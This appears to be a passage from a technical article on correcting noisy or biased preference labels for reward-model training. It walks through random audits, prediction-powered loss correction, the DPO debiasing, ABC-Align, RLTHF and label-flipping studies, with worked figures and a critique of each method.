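Developers who need to keep these pairs could record them as ties. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a tie counts as half a vote for each answer, which pulls the two scores together. This adds no cost beyond the checking already paid for, and it teaches the reward model where a preference would be arbitrary. A tie is the wrong label for a pair that raters couldn't decide because they lacked a source, since one of the answers may be false.

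## How can a small verified set correct a large unverified one?

A developer who already has a large set of quick labels can verify a few hundred of the same pairs to measure how often the quick labels are wrong and in which direction. The developer can then use that measurement to correct training on the remaining pairs.

### Auditing the quick labels

Suppose a developer has quick labels on 20,000 pairs and draws 400 of them at random for verification. At 20 minutes each, the checks take about 133 hours, or roughly $6,700 at $50 an hour. The checkers disagree with the quick label on 88 pairs, which is 22%. The usual 95% interval for a share p measured on n pairs is:

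p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here that gives 22% plus or minus 4 points, or 18 to 26%.

Disagreement overstates the error rate a little, because checkers make mistakes too. If they are wrong at a rate v, and their mistakes have nothing to do with those of the quick raters, then:

error rate of quick labels = (disagreement − v) / (1 − 2v)

With v at 5%, the estimate falls to 19%, with an interval of 14 to 23%. If the errors are random, the break-even cost ratio is then between 1.6 and 2.9, so a developer who pays ten times as much for a verified label should keep buying quick ones. If checkers and quick raters are misled by the same wrong answers, the true error rate is higher than this formula's estimate.

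To test whether the quick raters' errors are random, the developer compares error rates between groups of pairs. Suppose the checkers preferred the longer answer in 200 pairs and the shorter one in the other 200. The quick raters were wrong on 28 pairs (14%) in the first group and 60 (30%) in the second. This gap of 16 points has a 95% interval of about 8 to 24, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the quick raters favor longer answers. The developer can make the same comparison for a confident tone, the number of citations, or which model wrote the answer.

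A sample of 400 pairs measures rare problems imprecisely. In the earlier example, persuasive wrong answers made up 10% of pairs and won 65% of quick ratings. The sample would contain about 40 such pairs, so the 95% confidence interval for their error rate would be roughly 50 to 80%. Testing many features also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, about one harmless feature in 20 will look important, so the developer should choose a few features in advance or confirm a surprising result on new pairs.

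The pairs to verify must be chosen at random, because people left to choose tend to pick the ones that look doubtful. Pairs on which raters hesitated or disagreed contain more errors than average, so checking only those would make the error rate look too high. It would also miss the mistakes that all the raters made, since those are in pairs on which they agreed.

Checkers must give their own labels before seeing the quick ones. If seeing the quick labels makes them miss a third of the errors, the 88 disagreements drop to about 59 and the measured rate falls from 22% to 15%. Missing that many seems plausible, because Wu's participants rarely noticed when a page replaced the answer they had chosen with the one they had rejected.

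### Subtracting the measured gap

In this audit, quick raters chose the longer answer in 232 of the 400 pairs, or 58%, while checkers chose it in 50%. Suppose that across all 20,000 pairs the quick labels favour the longer answer 57% of the time. Subtracting the 8-point gap gives a corrected figure of 49%. If the developer had only replaced the 400 quick labels with the verified ones, the overall figure would have fallen from 57% to 56.8%.

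Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. To train a reward model with it, the developer applies the same subtraction to the loss:

1. Calculate the loss on the large set, using the quick labels.
2. Calculate the loss on the shared pairs (those with both kinds of label), once with their quick labels and once with their verified labels.
3. Subtract the difference between those two losses from the loss on the large set, and train on the result.

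corrected loss = quick loss on large set − (quick loss on shared pairs − verified loss on shared pairs)

The quick raters' mistakes change both quick losses by the same amount on average, so their effects cancel. The result is, on average, the loss that verified labels on every pair would have given. Unlike the loss correction for a known random error rate, this works even when the errors favour one kind of answer, and the developer doesn't need to know which kind.

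The weak point is that the whole correction rests on 400 pairs. In the example, the corrected share is typically off by 2.3 points, and the verified labels alone would be off by 2.5. The developer can do better by giving the quick labels only partial weight, λ:

corrected loss = verified loss on shared pairs + λ × (quick loss on large set − quick loss on shared pairs)

At λ = 1 this is the formula above, and at λ = 0 it uses only the verified labels. The best value here, about 0.56, reduces the typical error to 2.1 points, which is as precise as about 580 verified labels alone.

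The gain depends on how accurate the quick labels are. The table shows this for estimating one yes-or-no share close to 50%, assuming the checkers make no mistakes. The last column assumes the developer still has to buy both kinds of label and splits the budget between them in the best way.

| Error rate of quick labels | What 100 verified labels are worth with unlimited quick labels | Cost ratio above which buying both kinds beats buying only verified ones |
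|---|---|---|
| 10% | 278 verified labels | 4 |
| 20% | 156 | 9 |
| 30% | 119 | 23 |
| 40% | 104 | 98 |

If errors are random, quick labels with a 20% error rate are the better purchase whenever a verified label costs more than 2.8 times as much. Here it has to cost more than 9 times as much, because the developer is also paying for protection against shared errors. This threshold doesn't apply to a developer who already owns the quick labels, since with the right λ those labels can only help.

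### Debiased training on AI labels

Researchers have tested this kind of correction mainly on pseudo-labels, with a smaller set of human labels as the standard. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies it to direct preference optimisation and also allows for human-labeled answers that come from a different source than the large set. The method then weights each human-labeled pair by how much more likely the model behind the large set was to write those two answers than their actual source was. If it was twice as likely to write each answer, the pair counts four times. A developer who draws the audit sample at random from the large set doesn't need these weights.

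In most of their tests, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a dataset at random and then restored the correct label on a fifth of the pairs. In a separate test, they took the unverified labels from a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and used a much larger model in place of a human labeler. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The table shows how often the trained model's answer beat a comparison answer. The comparison answers differ between tasks, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

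| Task and cheap labels | Both kinds of label pooled | Corrected training | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model's labels | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction closed 77 to 92% of the gap between pooled and fully correct labels when the errors were random, but only 60% when they came from a weaker model. The weaker-model result is the better guide to shared errors, because a model's mistakes are systematic.

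Xia and colleagues did not train a model on the correct fifth alone, so their results don't show how much the unverified labels contributed. Pooling is a poor baseline by the squared rule. About 32% of the pooled labels are wrong, so the whole set is worth only 13% as much as a fully correct one, while the correct fifth by itself is worth 20%. Some of the improvement in the table probably comes from reducing the harm done by mixing wrong labels with correct ones.

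*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares its correction with simply pooling human and model labels, though for training image generators rather than reward models. People labeled 1,250 pairs of images, and the vision-language model Qwen labeled another 3,750. On PickScore, an automatic measure of how much people would like an image, the generator SDXL scored 22.57 with the human labels alone, 22.61 with both sets pooled and 22.83 with the correction. Training on human labels for all 5,000 pairs gave 22.84. An older generator, SD1.5, scored 21.76 with the human labels alone, 21.71 with both sets pooled and 21.91 with the correction.

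These differences are small, and much of them could be noise, because even labels no better than chance appeared to help. When Pham and colleagues took the labels from CLIP, which agreed with people only about half the time, corrected training on SD1.5 still scored 21.90, higher than training on the human labels alone.

With the number of human labels held at about 1,200, growing the AI-labeled set from 3,000 pairs to 98,000 had almost no effect on the corrected score, which stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. The uncorrected score peaked at 8,000 pairs and then fell. Once the AI-labeled set is large, the number of human labels limits the correction.

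Pham and colleagues also rewrite the corrected loss in a way that explains this limit. Pairs with only an unverified label keep that label. When a pair has both labels, any difference between them is multiplied by the total number of pairs divided by the number verified. If a quarter of the pairs are verified, each corrected mistake counts 4 times. If 400 of 20,000 are verified, each counts 50 times, so training depends heavily on which mistakes happen to be in the verified sample.

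### Accepting some bias for less noise

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, address this noise by dropping the requirement that the correction remove all bias. They work with gradients, the directions in which each training step adjusts the model. A gradient from verified labels points the right way on average but varies a lot when the labels are few. A gradient from a huge quick-labeled set hardly varies but points slightly wrong. ABC-Align gives the verified labels a weight a between 0 and 1. With an unlimited supply of quick labels, and with those used in the best way, the expected squared error of a step is:

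(1 − a)² B² + a² S/n

B is the size of the quick labels' systematic error, n is the number of verified labels in the step, and S is the part of the variation in verified gradients that the quick labels can't predict. Raising a reduces the bias in the first term and increases the noise in the second. The total is smallest at:

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

If S = 1, n = 100 and B = 0.1, then B² and S/n are both 0.01, and the best weight a is 0.5. The expected squared error is 0.005, half of what the fully unbiased correction or the quick labels alone would give. With 1,000 verified labels, a rises to 0.91 because the noise falls while the bias stays the same. If B is only 0.03, the best weight with 100 verified labels is 0.08, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the quick labels.

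The same formula applies to the audit example, where the quick labels were off by 8 points (B = 0.08) and S is about 0.17. With 400 verified pairs, their weight should be 0.94, so the developer loses little by removing the bias completely. With 20 verified pairs, it should be 0.43.

B and S are unknown during training, so for reward models ABC-Align adjusts its weights after every step. It splits the verified batch into two halves and compares them, so that random noise in one half isn't counted as bias. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains as long as a is below 1, and describe a variant that removes it gradually.

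The method was tested on reward models by training only the scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a public set of 80,000 preference pairs. In the most relevant test, 5% of the pairs kept their original labels and other reward models labeled the rest. One of these models disagreed with people mainly over style, such as length and formatting. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs.

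| Agreement of pseudo-labels with human labels | Human labels only | Both pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling did harm once agreement fell to 66%, but neither correction ever did worse than the human labels alone. The size of ABC-Align's advantage is harder to trust. In the last row, the pseudo-labels come from a model with a random scoring layer and are uninformative, yet ABC-Align gains five points from them, which its theory doesn't explain. ABC-Align also reached 77% with 1% human labels and 20% of the pseudo-labels flipped, which is hard to reconcile with its score of only about 68% in a separate test with more human labels (5%) and fewer flips (10%).

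In a test with direct preference optimisation, ABC-Align with 5% trusted labels was right on 72% of held-out pairs, while training on trusted labels alone was right on 68%, even with six times as many of them. However, the trusted labels came from UltraFeedback, which a language model had labeled.

### What changes when people give the quick labels

All of these studies correct labels produced by a model. The same arithmetic applies to quick human labels, but several conditions that a model meets automatically take some effort to meet with people.

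Each verified pair also needs a quick label from the same process as all the others. A model labels these pairs just as it labels the rest, but human raters may slow down if they know which pairs someone will check. The measured gap between quick and verified labels would then be too small. The developer should collect the quick labels first, then draw the sample of pairs to verify.

The quick raters must not have learned from the audited pairs used to correct them. Pham and colleagues point out that if the cheap labeler trains on the same human labels that later correct it, its labels will match the human ones on those pairs and the correction will shrink toward zero. The same problem arises when human raters are trained on audited pairs and then measured on those same pairs.

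Unlike a fixed model, raters also change. If a vendor hires new people or rewrites its guidelines, the gap measured on earlier labels no longer applies to the new ones. A small audit of each batch is safer than one large audit at the start.

Above all, the verified labels have to be more accurate than the unverified ones, because the correction moves the reward model toward whatever the checkers chose, including choices that came from bias or guessing.

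### Sending checkers the pairs a model finds hard

Most of the budget for a random audit goes to checking labels that turn out to be right. A developer can find more errors per hour by using a reward model to select which pairs to check.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, chose which pairs to label by predicted margin, the score gap the current model expects between the two answers. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, giving 28 possible pairs per prompt. They labeled one pair per prompt and compared three ways of choosing it. Training on the smallest-margin pairs produced a better model than training on random pairs, and training on the largest-margin pairs produced a worse one. The model had predicted the preferred answer only 54 to 55% of the time on small-margin pairs, so each label gave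 it new information. On large-margin pairs it had been right 61 to 63% of the time.

In one comparison by Yang and colleagues, training on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest margins gave a higher win rate than training on all 20,000, so leaving out a quarter of the labels improved the result. They give no general figure for the labels saved. They also found that it is better to use more of the labeling budget in early rounds of training than in later ones.

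A reward model supplied the labels in these experiments, so they contain no errors from fatigue on pairs where the two responses are close in quality. People probably err most on these pairs, which is a reason to verify them, except where the choice is a matter of taste.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, combine selection with AI labeling, in five steps:

1. A general language model, such as GPT-4o, labels every pair.
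2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and rank the pairs by how strongly it agrees with each label.
3. At the bottom of the ranking, where the reward model contradicts the label most strongly, they flip the label automatically. People label the pairs just above that region.
4. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels near the top of the ranking. Doubtful AI labels stay out.
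5. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

On Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate. Accuracy rose to 89.6% when people labeled 6% of the pairs, or roughly 9,700 of 161,000. On Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% human labels. The accuracy gain per human label was 15.9 times as large on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as large on the summaries, as when people labeled randomly chosen pairs. A chatbot trained on the resulting HH-RLHF labels beat its starting model 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for one trained only on human labels.

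How the human labels were used in training mattered as much as which pairs they covered. The full method, which repeated the human labels and removed doubtful AI ones, reached 87.7% accuracy after five rounds. Without those two steps, the human labels had almost no effect when mixed with thousands of uncorrected ones, and accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 75.7% with no human labels at all.

The savings are probably smaller with real checkers. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all of HH-RLHF's human labels, flipped the 25% that it disagreed with, and treated the result as the truth. For the summaries, they flipped 20%. Because a reward model helped define the mistakes, they are easier to detect with a method that relies on a reward model. The 89.6% is also far above the 67 to 77% that reward models reached in the earlier experiments on unaltered labels.

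### Mistakes the model is sure about

Selection by margin can miss confident errors that raters share, as can the uncertainty sampling that Mallen and Belrose tried. The more raters share an error, the more often selection by margin misses it. If a persuasive wrong answer wins 65% of quick labels, the learned reward gap is fairly small, at 0.62, so checkers will see some of these pairs. If it wins 95%, the gap is 2.9, and checkers will see hardly any.

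RLTHF's ranking has a related problem when most labels share the same mistake. If 65 of 100 labels prefer a persuasive wrong answer, the reward model's preferences contradict the 35 correct labels, which puts them at the bottom of the ranking. If people check those 35, they confirm them, and counting each one four times gives the right answers 140 votes to 65. But if the 35 fall in the part of the ranking where labels are flipped without a check, all 100 labels end up wrong. And when a single AI model has labeled every pair, as in RLTHF, it may make the same mistake each time, so that no label contradicts the others.

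Xu and colleagues check the region where the reward model and the labels agree, but with fewer than 0.1% of the pairs. For a quarter of HH-RLHF, about 40,000 pairs, that is at most 40 checks. If 2% of the confident labels share a mistake, a sample of 40 has a 45% chance of including none of those labels. The check can therefore reveal that the AI misunderstood the task, but it can easily miss a single recurring mistake.

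The developer therefore needs to reserve part of the verification budget for random pairs. A practical compromise is to give every pair some chance of being checked, give uncertain pairs a higher chance, and weight each checked pair by one divided by its chance. If uncertain pairs have a 20% chance and confident ones 1%, their weights are 5 and 100. The weighted sample still gives an unbiased error rate and correction, but a single error among the confident pairs changes the estimate a lot.

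### Letting a model flip labels unchecked

The label flipping that Xu and colleagues used to prepare their data follows a 2024 paper, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, and developers can also use it on its own to clean labels. They train a reward model on the full set of labels, then use it to score the same pairs. Where the model scores the rejected answer higher, they treat the label as a mistake and reverse it. This requires only computing time, with no human checking.

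Flipping labels seems to help on average. Xu and colleagues trained chatbots on the labels before and after flipping. On HH-RLHF the win rate against the starting model rose from 51.0% to 55.7%, and on the summaries from 59.4% to 60.2%. We would expect this if many errors are random, because a reward model trained on all the labels together can correct a stray one.

But the flips also reverse correct labels. If 10 to 15% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, as Wu estimates, then flipping 25% of the labels reversed correct ones in at least 10% of the dataset, including some that recorded a real minority preference.

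The method makes shared errors more common even as it lowers the overall error rate. In the example with 10% persuasive pairs and an overall error rate of 20%, a reward model that has learned the majority view perfectly would correct every error on the ordinary pairs but reverse every correct label on the persuasive ones. The overall error rate would fall to 10%, but every persuasive pair would be mislabeled.

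A small amount of verification makes flipping much safer. Before flipping any labels, the developer can have checkers label 200 random pairs from those the model flagged, without seeing the existing labels. If the model is right about 70% of them, flipping cuts the error rate in the flagged group from 70% to 30%. If it is right about half, the flagged labels are no better than chance, and the developer should drop them. The developer should also check groups such as long answers or answers with many citations separately, because a model can be right about most of its flags overall and still be wrong about nearly all of them in one group.
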